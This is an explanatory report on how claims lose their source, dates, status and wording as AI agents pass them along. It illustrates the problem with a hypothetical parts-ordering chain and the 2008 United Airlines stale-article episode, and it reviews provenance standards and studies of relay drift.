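# Provenance and Freshness of Information Relayed Between Cooperating AI Agents

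## What a fact loses as it passes between agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine, a file store or an ordering system. Developers often set several agents to work on one task, partly because a single model can read only a limited amount of text at once. One agent might search the web while a second condenses the results and a third acts on the summary. A handoff occurs when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Much of what agents hand off consists of claims, which are single statements that can be true or false, such as a statement of a price, a deadline or a delivery time.

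When one agent reads a web page and relays a fact from it, the receiving agent has to act on a sentence or two without having read the page. People in offices face the same problem and cope fairly well, because they usually remember who told them and can ask that person. An agent has only the text it was given, so whatever that text leaves out is lost unless the agent can find it again.

### How agents exchange information

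The most direct channel is a message. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms. In the looser form, the system puts one agent's text into the next agent's prompt, often after tidying it up. The stricter form uses a fixed format, with fields such as the task type, input data and results. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a published format for messages between agents, defines a message as one turn of communication with a role and one or more parts, which can hold text, files or data. Google Cloud's documentation lists seven fields for a message: identifiers for the message, its context and its task, then the role, the content, a metadata object and a list of extensions. None of these fields is specifically for a claim's source or date, so whether they reach the next agent depends on the developer, who can put them in the metadata.

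Agents can also communicate through shared memory, where one agent writes an entry and others read it later. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which agents have no direct contact and put everything on a common board. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) traces a shift from separate memories to shared stores, which reduced duplicated work but introduced clutter and competing writes. According to Hua and colleagues, systems typically label a memory entry with who added it, when, and what type of data it holds. These labels describe how the entry was written to the store, so an entry can have all of them and still not identify the original source or its date.

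When a history grows too long to pass on whole, an agent summarizes it and the next agent continues from the summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "efficient but lossy", compared with passing on the full history, which is expensive and quickly fills the next agent's capacity. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compared five ways of passing output along and found that full content was redundant, but that a short message could omit what the next agent needed.

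Facts can also be lost when agents summarise earlier summaries. In a common design, each new summary is written from the previous one and any new material, without going back to the full record. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents play small games with hidden rules and leave 300-character notes for their successors. Most of the knowledge loss came from summarising summaries. When each writer could read the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Liu's agents had to work out the rules, which is harder than copying a stated figure, so these percentages do not apply directly to facts such as a delivery time.

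### A 40-day delivery time

In a hypothetical example, a company buys parts through three agents. On 3 March, a search agent reads a supplier's notice dated 10 January that gives a delivery time of 40 days. On 5 March, a summarising agent passes on the figure without a date. On 20 March, a planning agent orders parts and counts on having them by 29 April.

| Date | Event | Name of the date | Days before the order |
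|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The supplier issues the notice | Source date | 69 |
| 3 March | The search agent reads it | Retrieval date | 17 |
| 5 March | The summarising agent passes the figure on | Relay date | 15 |
| 20 March | The planning agent places the order | Time of use | 0 |

The claim is 69 days old when it is used, but it looks 15 days old to anyone who sees only the last message. Most of the hidden age built up before any agent handled the information, because the notice was already 52 days old when the search agent read it.

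The source date is when the original source stated the claim, and it shows how long the supplier has had to change its terms. The retrieval date, when an agent first read the source, can matter too. If the search agent had read a live page that the supplier keeps current, the retrieval date of 3 March would be good evidence that the figure was correct that day. But the text of a dated notice stays the same even if the supplier has since moved to 60 days, so reading it on 3 March does not show that the figure was still correct. The relay date, when an agent passed the claim on, gives no information about delivery times, although it is the date that software most readily attaches.

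*LEDGER* (2026) similarly distinguishes two times in agent memory: valid time, the period in which a value was true, and recording time, when the memory recorded it. For the supplier's figure, valid time had begun by 10 January, and nobody in the chain knows whether it has ended. A system cannot calculate one time from the other, because either can come first. *Time and Space* (2026) gives the examples of a ticket bought on 26 January for travel two days later and a photograph from 2023 that its owner imports in 2024.

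Freshness, unlike age, is how likely a claim is to be true when an agent uses it, which depends on how often such facts change. A 69-day-old figure of 40 days is probably fine if the supplier has quoted 40 days for a decade, but suspect if the supplier revises its terms every month.

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. This definition follows a broader one in W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), which covers information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing" a piece of data that can be used to judge its reliability. For the delivery time, the provenance would include the notice, the search agent that read it and the summarising agent that reworded it.

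A claim also has a status: verified, merely reported, inferred or unsupported. The 40-day figure is merely reported, because the supplier stated it and nobody compared it with actual deliveries or asked again before ordering. The arrival date of 29 April is inferred, because the planning agent computed it from the order date and the 40-day figure.

### Four losses

A careful message on 5 March might have read, "The supplier's notice of 10 January, read on 3 March, gives a delivery time of 40 days." If the message had instead read, "Delivery takes 40 days," it would have kept the number but lost the source, the dates and the status. A message can also lose any one of these and keep the others.

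The best-documented loss is that of the source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research systems, in which several agents search the web and write a long report with citations. They compared the flow of information to a game of telephone. An agent can rely on input that already lacks a citation, or drop some or all of the citations from its own output. They measured citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, at 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

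Those figures count both lost sources and invented statements, in proportions that vary widely between systems. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in final reports were inventions, so its very low score mostly reflects invention rather than lost sources. MS-Agent shows the loss of sources more clearly. Almost all the errors made by its orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report, involved citations, and some of its reports cited the internal identifiers of another agent's notes instead of documents. Those identifiers look like citations, but they are useless to anyone outside the system.

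Without a usable reference, checking a claim means redoing the research. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recounts a case in which evaluators had to reread an agent's code and execution logs to reconstruct what it had done, which took hours of expert time. Designers can avoid at least part of this work. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which reader agents attach identifiers to their evidence, and the agent that merges the evidence keeps those identifiers.

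A missing date is harder to notice, because a sentence without one still reads as complete. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) tested several ways of storing long conversations. On questions about time, 50.2% of answers were correct with a store of timestamped verbatim passages, and 0.9% with rolling summaries. The summaries did badly on every kind of question (5.7% overall, against 43.9% for the verbatim store), so lost dates cannot explain the whole gap. But one of An's examples does show a date being lost. A system that relies on summaries was asked when a woman called Caroline went to a support group. It still had a record of the visit, but answered that the specific date was not provided. The date, 7 May 2023, could be found from the original conversation.

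A fact's date can also be replaced by a later one, which is arguably worse than losing it, because a missing date is at least noticeable. The 5 March on the summarising agent's message looks plausible, so the planning agent has no reason to suspect that it is the date of the message and not of the fact. The way a system displays dates also matters. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated facts in agent memory, found that the harm from contradictory old and new entries depends partly on whether the prompt shows the year.

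Third, a reported claim can be reworded as an established fact, as when "The supplier reports 40 days" becomes "delivery takes 40 days". Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, observed this in mem0 and LangMem, two commercial products that consolidate conversations into short stored memories. Kwon fed them four conversations in which someone mentioned early on that Alice was an administrator. She later lost that role, but the conversations didn't mention the change. Both products stored her promotion as a plain fact in all four cases, with no indication of its age. An agent that controlled access then granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other, although Alice should by then have had only a viewer's rights. When the conversations included the correction, the agent granted none. The test used 16 constructed requests per condition, so the percentages don't indicate how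 often this happens in practice, but they show that a remark that used to be true can lead an agent to grant access wrongly, even without an attacker or a lie.

Message formats do little to prevent this loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists eight message types, adapted from an older language for software agents. The type for sharing findings is "inform", which means that the sender believes the statement. None of the eight marks a statement as something the sender merely heard, so hearsay can be passed on as belief. Firm requirements can also be weakened. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents handoffs that still mention a missing approval but no longer present it as a reason to stop.

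Finally, the content itself may change. Forty days becomes "about six weeks", then "a month and a half", and the planning agent ends up working with roughly 45 days. Or someone summarizes 40 days as 40 working days, which is eight weeks. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured such drift over five text-only handoffs and tracked a claim's content separately from its status, source, evidence and history. That separation is worth keeping because a check that compares only the number in the notice with the number in the order would pass the supplier example.

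### How the losses compound

Most of these losses are manageable on their own. A planning agent that has the source but no date can open the notice and find 10 January on it. One that has the date but no source can see that the figure is 69 days old, and can hold the order or start a new search. An agent with neither cannot recheck the claim and does not know that it should. The flat wording removes the last cue that the claim needs checking. If the figure has also changed in relaying, even an agent that happens to find the notice will have more trouble recognizing it as the source, because "about six weeks" matches no line in it.

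Restoring the date would help but would not guarantee a good decision. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later information implicitly undercuts an earlier memory. Models were very prone to accept questions that presupposed the outdated fact, and even when they recognised a memory as outdated, they did not always apply the newer information. An instruction such as "book the assembly line for when the parts arrive on 29 April" presupposes the delivery date in the same way.

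The example also shows how an old claim acquires new dates. The arrival on 29 April is a derived claim, meaning one that an agent computes or infers from earlier claims. The planning agent sends it on 20 March. Suppose the supplier had changed its lead time to 60 days in February. The parts then arrive on 19 May, the assembly line stands idle for 20 days, and anyone who investigates finds a recent message with correct arithmetic and no mention of the January notice.

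### What older fields contribute

Researchers in other fields worked on parts of this problem long before language models. The W3C standard for data lineage covers who produced a piece of data, through which processing steps, in which version and from what earlier data. A cache keeps a copy of data so that a program need not fetch the original each time, and cache designers had to decide when a copy expires and how to tell its holders that the original has changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) cites the caching literature, although an agent, unlike a cache, usually rewrites what it stored. Research on rumour and retelling deals with this rewriting. Psychologists have passed stories along chains of people since Frederic Bartlett's experiments of 1932, and later models, which Liu cites, predict that what survives drifts towards what each person in the chain already expected. Sensor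 fusion, which combines readings from several instruments into one estimate, handles repeated evidence, and one of its basic cautions is that two readings with a shared error are not independent. If a second search agent had read the same notice, the planning agent would have had two reports of 40 days but only one source.

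## Recording the source and the dates when a fact is retrieved

Only the agent that retrieves a fact from a web page can reliably record the fact's source and dates. That agent can see the page's address, its exact wording and usually a date. Later agents may be unable to recover these details because the publisher may have rewritten the page or taken it down, and even an unchanged page doesn't show when another agent read it.

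### What to capture at first reading

The record starts with an address that any other agent can open, such as a web address or the path of a shared file. The internal note numbers cited in some MS-Agent reports would not qualify. The relevant passage follows, copied word for word. For the supplier's notice, it might be "Delivery time is 40 calendar days from receipt of order", which would settle any later doubt about whether the 40 days are calendar days or working days.

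The agent also needs a way to tell whether the source has changed since it was retrieved. It can record a content hash, a short string computed from the text that in practice changes whenever the text does. If the planning agent opened the notice again on 20 March and got the same hash, it would have the same text that the search agent read. The program should hash only the article's text, because a new advertisement or today's date in the page header would also change the hash. Lost wording cannot be recovered from a hash, which is another reason to save the passage. Some publishers number their versions, in which case the agent can record the version number instead.

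The record also includes the source date, which has to come from the source itself, and the retrieval date. The software that fetches the page should write the retrieval date from its own clock, with the time zone, because a language model has no clock and any date it supplied would be a guess.

The last item is the period the claim covers, which can differ from both dates. A notice dated 10 January might give a delivery time that applies from 1 February, or the average delivery time for the previous year.

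Databases store this period, the valid time, separately from the recording time, which helps when news arrives late. Suppose the company learns on 2 April that the supplier had changed its delivery time to 60 days on 15 February. If the store overwrites 40 with 60, the order of 20 March looks like a mistake. If it keeps both entries with both times, the company can see that the delivery time on 20 March was 60 days but its records that day showed 40, so the planning agent reasoned correctly from the information it had. The retrieval date can usually serve as the recording time, unless the agent reads a page on one day and the store receives the fact on another.

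### The United Airlines case

On 10 December 2002 the Chicago Tribune published an article on the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. The article stayed in an online archive that the Tribune Company's newspapers shared. In September 2008 a search engine and then a person treated the article as new, and the parent company's share price fell by about three quarters within minutes.

Tribune Company's *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008) traces the confusion to a single visit to the article at 1:00 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September. Traffic was so low at that hour that, in the company's view, one visit put the article on a list of most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. Google's crawler, which collects pages for its search services, followed the new link about 36 minutes later.

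In *Update on United Airlines story*, Google product manager Josh Cohen (2008) wrote that the article had no dateline, but the page displayed "September 7, 2008" above it, and Google News indexed the article under the date of the crawl. Google had no date for the article itself, but it could place the link's appearance within a 19-minute window because its crawler had fetched the same section of the site shortly before.

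The misdated article went unnoticed for about 33 hours, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On Monday morning, a reporter for the investment newsletter Income Securities Advisors found it while searching the web for recent bankruptcies. The newsletter's publisher told the Los Angeles Times (*Old Web news causes crash in UAL shares*, 2008) that the reporter trusted the story because of its date and because the page also had an item on Hurricane Ike, which was then in the news. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what followed.

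| Eastern time, 8 September 2008 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The newsletter sends a summary to Bloomberg's professional service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline citing the article appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg posts a denial by United | |
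| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The stock closed 11.2% below Friday's closing price. At the low, the company had lost roughly $1.2 billion in market value, and five large airlines together had lost roughly $3.5 billion. Nasdaq let the trades stand, so investors who had sold at $3 bore the loss.

Much of the damage came from using other dates in place of the missing source date. The date in the page header showed when the site displayed the page, and the crawl date showed when Google's program fetched it. Neither showed when the Chicago Tribune wrote the story. Time zones also caused some confusion. Tribune complained that Google had dated the article 6 September, which would fit a crawl at 10:36 p.m. in California, when it was already the 7th in Florida. The Los Angeles Times put the newsletter's message at about 11 a.m. Pacific time, which would have been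 an hour and a half after trading resumed.

A careful reader could have caught the error without a dateline. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12. According to Tribune, the article's address had not changed, and Google's crawler had already fetched the article on 2 and 3 September. Cohen wrote that Google News first crawled it after following the new link, so the two accounts conflict, or perhaps describe different Google services. If Tribune was right, comparing the address and a hash of the text with the earlier copies would also have shown that the story was old.

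### What servers and tools supply

Web servers send some dates automatically, in header fields that accompany each page. Under the HTTP standard, RFC 9110 of 2022, a server that has a clock must include a Date field in successful responses. This field gives the time the server produced the response, so it can confirm a retrieval date but not when the text was written. The Last-Modified field gives the time the content last changed, according to the server. The ETag field is a version label that the server chooses, and it is meaningful only for that address on that server. The standard recommends sending Last-Modified and ETag where the server can determine them, but many servers omit them, especially for pages assembled on request.

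Last-Modified is easy to mistake for the source date. Suppose the supplier moved its website to new software on 24 February, and the server now gives that as the notice's modification date. A tool that recorded it as the source date would make the notice look 45 days newer than it is.

Agents often reach data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and files. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version on 28 July. The protocol distinguishes resources, which an agent reads by address, from tools, which it calls like functions.

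Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) requires an address for each resource but makes the date, a `lastModified` annotation, optional. The annotation's meaning is loose, since the protocol's schema includes "timestamp when the resource was attached" among its examples. Following that example, a server could give today's date for a 2002 article that someone attached to a conversation this morning.

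Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July version also made a time-to-live compulsory when an agent reads a resource. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) says this period starts when the client receives the data, and treats it as a hint about reuse, not a guarantee that the data will stay the same. A six-year-old article can therefore arrive with a time-to-live of five minutes. The value may not reflect any judgement about the source either, because the default in the Python kit is zero, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation for the kit, *Caching hints*.

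Tool results carry even less of this information, which matters because web search usually reaches an agent as a tool. They are not among the results that must have a time-to-live, and their only standard date field is the same optional annotation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes an example in which a tool returns the "current weather in New York" as 72°F and partly cloudy, with no time of observation. In another example, a strict format requires temperature, conditions and humidity but no time, even though weather changes quickly.

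| Field | Obligation | What it can contribute to a claim record |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Date | Required if the server has a clock | Support for the retrieval date |
| HTTP Last-Modified | Recommended where the server can determine it | A latest possible date for the text |
| HTTP ETag | Recommended where the server can determine it | A version label |
| MCP resource address | Required | The address |
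| MCP `lastModified` | Optional | A hint that needs checking |
| MCP time-to-live | Required for resource reads, absent from tool results | Nothing about the source date |

Developers can close the gap themselves, because MCP lets a tool declare a format for its structured results and requires the server to follow it. A search tool could require an address, a passage, a source date and a retrieval date for every result. But a required field may lead the tool to fill in a value even when it has found none.

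### When the date is missing

The format needs a way to record that the agent looked for a source date and found none, because an empty field could also mean that nobody looked. An agent should never copy the retrieval date into the source date field.

An agent that finds no publication date can still record the latest date the text could have been published. A text that an agent read on 3 March existed by 3 March, and a trustworthy Last-Modified date may make that limit earlier. For the United Airlines article, the agent could have written "no date found in the article; published no later than 7 September 2008". Anyone reading that entry would have known that the story could be years old. If the agent infers a date from the content, as it might have done from the 97-cent share price, it should mark the date as inferred and note the clue.

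### The W3C model and PROV-AGENT

A common structure lets different systems read such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines one using entities, activities and agents. An entity is something with fixed aspects, such as a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity, and in this model it can be a person or an organisation as well as software. Because entities have fixed aspects, a page that changes is a series of entities. W3C treats the BBC's news home page of 3 April 2012 as a different entity from the next day's page, even though both had the same address.

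Relations connect these things. In the notation that W3C provides, the first reading of the supplier's notice looks like this:

```
wasGeneratedBy(ex:notice, -, 2026-01-10T00:00:00)
wasAttributedTo(ex:notice, ex:supplier)
used(ex:reading, ex:notice, 2026-03-03T09:14:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:reading, ex:searchAgent)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:claim, ex:reading, 2026-03-03T09:14:20)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:claim, ex:notice)
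```

The first line holds the source date. Its hyphen marks a missing element, the unknown activity that produced the notice, and midnight is a placeholder because the notice gives only a day. The second line attributes the notice to the supplier. The next two lines record that the search agent was responsible for a reading that used the notice on 3 March. The reading produced the claim. The last line is a derivation, which W3C defines as the transformation of one entity into another or the construction of a new entity from an existing one. More specific types exist for quotations, revisions and primary sources.

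All the times are optional, so a record can comply with the standard without having any dates. The model also has no standard element for the period a claim is about, although a designer can add one as an attribute.

W3C also cautions that an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a painter may mix a colour and never apply it to the canvas. This distinction is important for language models because an agent may have ten documents in its prompt and take a figure from only one of them, or from none.

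*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to language-model agents. It makes the AI agent a subtype of W3C's agent and adds tool executions and model invocations as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. A model invocation uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response that the system attributes to the agent. The record includes the model's name, provider and settings. The developer adds one line of code above each tool and wraps the language model. The software then captures inputs and outputs automatically, so the record doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

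Souza and colleagues tried this on a workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for printing metal parts. For each layer, a physics model scores the possible control settings and an agent chooses one. That choice feeds into the decision for the next layer. With the recorded graph, a user can start from a surprising decision and find the prompt and response behind it, trace it back to the original sensor data, or follow its effects through later layers. The evaluation was preliminary and consisted of example queries like these.

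The design suits printer sensor data better than web search results. Sensor readings reach the agent almost as soon as the sensors produce them, so it makes little difference whether the record gives the time of the reading or of its arrival. But the supplier's notice was 52 days old when it arrived, and PROV-AGENT describes no field for a document's own date. The graph also links a response to the prompt as a whole, so if the prompt contained ten notices, the graph alone would not show which one contained the 40-day figure.

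### Where a value came from and why it is in the answer

Database researchers have a more exact way to trace a value. In 2001 Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan distinguished where-provenance, the place from which a database copied a value, from why-provenance, the rows that justify its presence in the answer. Two rows are enough to see the difference:

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
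| A | Delivery times | Supplier 12, 40 days |
| B | Approved suppliers | Supplier 12 |

A database query for the delivery times of approved suppliers returns 40 days. The answer's where-provenance is the single cell in row A that contains "40 days". Its why-provenance is both row A and row B, because the answer also depends on the approval recorded in row B. If the company deletes row B, the query will no longer return 40 days, even though the cell in row A is unchanged.

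Likewise, when an agent takes a value from a document, it should save the passage that contains the value and any passage that limits it. Suppose the second paragraph of the supplier's notice gives the delivery time, and the fourth limits it to standard orders. An agent that saves only the second paragraph can later prove that it copied the number correctly, but it can't tell from that paragraph that the number doesn't apply to a custom part.

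A database can work out both kinds of provenance from the query, because the query determines exactly which rows contribute to the result. A language model has no such query, so although it can name the passages it relied on, it may name the wrong ones. Later agents should treat the links between its answer and those passages as claims that need checking.

### Recording by document, passage or claim

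How finely to record sources and dates depends mostly on the overhead. A search agent that reads 30 pages, finds two useful passages on each, and draws two claims from each passage would need 30 records if it keeps one per page, 60 if it keeps one per passage, and 120 if it keeps one per claim.

| Level | Records | What a later agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 30 | How old the page is and whether it has changed |
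| Passage | 60 | Also whether the wording supports the claim, without rereading the page |
| Claim | 120 | Also the period, conditions and status of each statement separately |

Records at every level take up little disk space. At roughly 200 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), the 120 claim records total 24,000 tokens, which is a lot to add to another agent's prompt. The model's work takes more resources than storage. Ordinary software can make a document record on its own, but a model has to pick out the passages and split them into claims, and it may misread something each time.

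The finest level is useful when one document contains claims of different kinds. If the supplier's notice gives both the current delivery time and last year's average, a document record gives both the same date, and an agent could easily mistake the average for a current promise. Passage records are a reasonable default, which is consistent with An's results for dated verbatim passages. Claim records are worth the extra work for facts that an agent will act on, such as prices, deadlines and permissions. Each claim record can point to a shared document record instead of repeating the address, hash and dates.

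### The full record for the supplier's notice

The planning agent will order parts on the strength of the 40-day figure, so it deserves a record of its own. With the shared document fields written out, the record on 3 March would look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's delivery time is 40 calendar days |
| Publisher | The supplier |
| Address | /notices/114 on the supplier's website |
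| Exact passage | "Delivery time is 40 calendar days from receipt of order." (paragraph 2) |
| Conditions | Standard orders only (paragraph 4, saved with the record) |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the notice's text, starting 9c41 |
| Version label | ETag "n114-3" |
| Source date | 10 January 2026, printed at the top of the notice |
| Server's modification date | 24 February 2026, not used as the source date |
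| Retrieval date | 3 March 2026, 09:14 UTC, from the fetching software's clock |
| Period the claim is about | From 10 January 2026 at the latest; no end date found |
| Status | Reported by the supplier; nobody has verified it |
| History | The search agent read the notice and extracted the claim on 3 March 2026 |

Software can fill in the address, hash, version label, modification date and retrieval date without the model. The model has to find the passage, the printed date, the conditions and the period. A program can check part of the model's work by searching the fetched text for the quoted passage and rejecting the record if the words aren't there. The same program can confirm that "10 January 2026" appears in the notice, but a reader has to judge whether that is the date of the notice or of something the notice mentions.

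## Handing a claim to another agent with its record attached

The record that the search agent made on 3 March helps the planning agent only if the summarising agent passes it on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how retelling changes a message. In his story chains of 1932, one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. The stories grew shorter and more conventional, and unfamiliar names and details tended to disappear.

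Gordon Allport and Leo Postman adapted the method to rumour in the 1940s. Someone who could see a picture described it to a person who could not, who then described it to the next person. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, although the experimenters had asked for accuracy. Allport and Postman also noticed that even when the first description was in the past tense, listeners soon retold the scene as if it were happening now. This change is particularly harmful for a share price or a delivery time, because it removes the sign that the claim may be out of date.

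### Chains of language models

Bartlett's participants worked from memory, but a language model has the incoming text in its prompt and could in principle copy every word. How much it changes the text depends heavily on the instructions it is given.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, GPT-4o mini among them. They told the models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They tracked four properties: toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

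final value = a + s × initial value

If the slope s is close to 1, differences between the starting texts survive the chain. If s is close to 0, all texts end up with much the same value. For slopes in between, chains converge on the value a / (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The pull toward it was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Reading difficulty could look unchanged after one step and still change dramatically over many, so testing a single handoff is a poor way to predict what happens over a long chain.

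Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts survived, which Perez and colleagues did not. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, they had models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, it was a bus in the text that had received a fine, of $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 survived, but its currency and meaning had changed, so a program that only searched for the number would have missed the errors.

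To score the texts, Mohamed and colleagues had another model split each one into small statements and compare them with the original. In the hardest condition, where every round passed through four languages, the original still supported only about 5% of the statements after ten rounds (50 translations). Accuracy held up better when the randomness of the model's word choice was close to zero, slipping a little in the first two rounds and then holding steady. Stricter prompts also preserved more.

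The models in these experiments had seven to nine billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't predict how current models would do. Repeated translation is also a harsher test than an ordinary handoff. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the effect of the instructions. It reruns a 15-agent chain whose original prompt told agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

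Another condition told agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and its results did not differ significantly from those with no instruction. This is weak evidence that the two conditions are equivalent, because the estimated gap between them was four times the gap produced by removing the accuracy instruction, though much less certain. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw because the paper studies whether simulated societies behave like human ones, but the same result gives a designer who wants facts to arrive intact a reason to keep the instruction.

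### Cao and Dou's experiment

Telling a model to be accurate gives it no new information to work with. Cao and Dou tested whether agents relay claims more accurately when a record of each claim's status and source is attached. They used claims labeled "not enough info" in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia. The label means that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Each claim passed through five agents, and each agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next.

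In the text-only condition, an agent received the previous agent's text and returned plain text. In the structured condition, it received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and returned all of this as a JSON object. Cao and Dou ran a separate chain for each of five small open models, using the same model at all five stages. They also ran a mixed chain of Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, always in that order. Every claim went through each set-up three times.

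To score each output, Cao and Dou used a model to estimate whether the output follows from the original claim and whether the original follows from the output. If both do, the two are equivalent. If only the original follows from the output, the output has added something, and if only the output follows from the original, it has dropped something. The results after the fifth agent were as follows.

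| Output compared with the original claim | One model, text only | One model, structured | Mixed chain, text only | Mixed chain, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Information added | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Information dropped | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Meaning lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

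Cao and Dou also measured how much of each output was made up of details that neither the claim nor the evidence supported. At the end of the mixed chain, the share was 59% in the text-only version and 3% in the structured version.

The mixed chain looks quite different stage by stage.

| Stage | Model | Equivalent, text only | Equivalent, structured | Complete record returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
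| 1 | Qwen | 93.53% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Gemma | 90.33% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Llama | 79.27% | 100% | 99.67% |
| 4 | Mistral | 41.60% | 95.80% | 64.60% |
| 5 | Granite | 31.33% | 95.73% | 99.93% |

More than half of the text-only decline happened at the Mistral stage, and Mistral returned the complete record in only 64.6% of its outputs. Because the models always ran in the same order, the experiment can't show whether the model or its position in the chain caused these losses. Averages for a whole chain can hide losses concentrated at one stage.

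### Did the provenance help, or the format?

The gap between the conditions is very large, but they differed in more than provenance. The structured prompt put the claim in a labelled field and asked for the same field back, which encourages copying, while the text-only prompt asked for a summary, which encourages rewriting. A chain that used the JSON format containing only the claim would show how much of the gain comes from the format alone, but Cao and Dou did not run one. They leave the contribution of the individual components to future work.

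The word "verified" in the task may also have widened the gap. No agent could verify anything, so a text-only agent might have read the word as a request to correct claims that looked wrong. That would help explain why a fifth of the final outputs in the mixed chain contradicted the original. In the structured condition, the status field showed that the claim lacked support, which may have discouraged such corrections. If so, part of the status field's benefit came from offsetting an instruction that a designer could leave out.

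The claims were also short, and repeating a single sentence is often the best way to summarize it. Most agents have to compress pages of material and can't copy everything. The result still shows that small models can keep a claim almost intact through five handoffs when they have a fixed format to fill in, but not yet that knowing the source makes a model more careful with the claim.

Each preservation rate covers a single stage. An output passed if it matched the record that the agent had received at that stage, so Granite's 99.93% doesn't mean that the records had survived Mistral. The stage rates do limit how many chains could have passed every stage. In the mixed chain, the range is narrow, from 64.2% to 64.6%, because nearly all the failures happened at one stage. In the single-model chains, the rates at the five stages were 90.51%, 84.32%, 91.92%, 93.57% and 91.45%. Between 52% and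 84% of those chains passed every stage, with the low figure applying if the failures never overlapped and the high figure if they always hit the same chains. The final stage's 91.45% therefore overstates how many chains passed throughout.

### Nobody has measured the loss of dates

Cao and Dou's records contained no dates, and no published study appears to have measured how often dates are lost over a series of handoffs. In related work, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents allow for elapsed time when they decide to use a tool, and *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system that converts phrases such as "last week" into absolute dates and notes who said what. That conversion is worth doing before any handoff, because "last week" means different days to a reader on 3 March and a reader on 20 March.

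Cao and Dou's set-up would need only small changes to fill the gap. Each record could include a source date and a retrieval date, and the researchers could count after every stage how many outputs kept both dates, dropped one, or replaced the source date with a later one.

### Three ways to send the record

A designer can state the provenance in the message text, ask the model to copy a set of fields, or let the surrounding software carry the record and give the model only an identifier. The summarising agent's message of 5 March might take any of these forms.

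| | Prose | Fields that the model copies | Record that the software carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the message contains | "The supplier's notice of 10 January, read on 3 March, gives a delivery time of 40 days" | The claim and its full record, written out again | "Delivery takes 40 days [c-0412]" |
| What the model has to do | Decide to repeat the source and dates | Copy every field exactly | Keep the identifier next to the right claim |
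| Likely failure | The next summary drops the details | A field changes or disappears | The identifier ends up beside a claim that has changed |
| What simple software can check | Very little | Each field against the record received | Whether the identifier exists |
| Use outside the system | Anyone can read it | Anyone who knows the format can read it | Recipients need access to the stored record |

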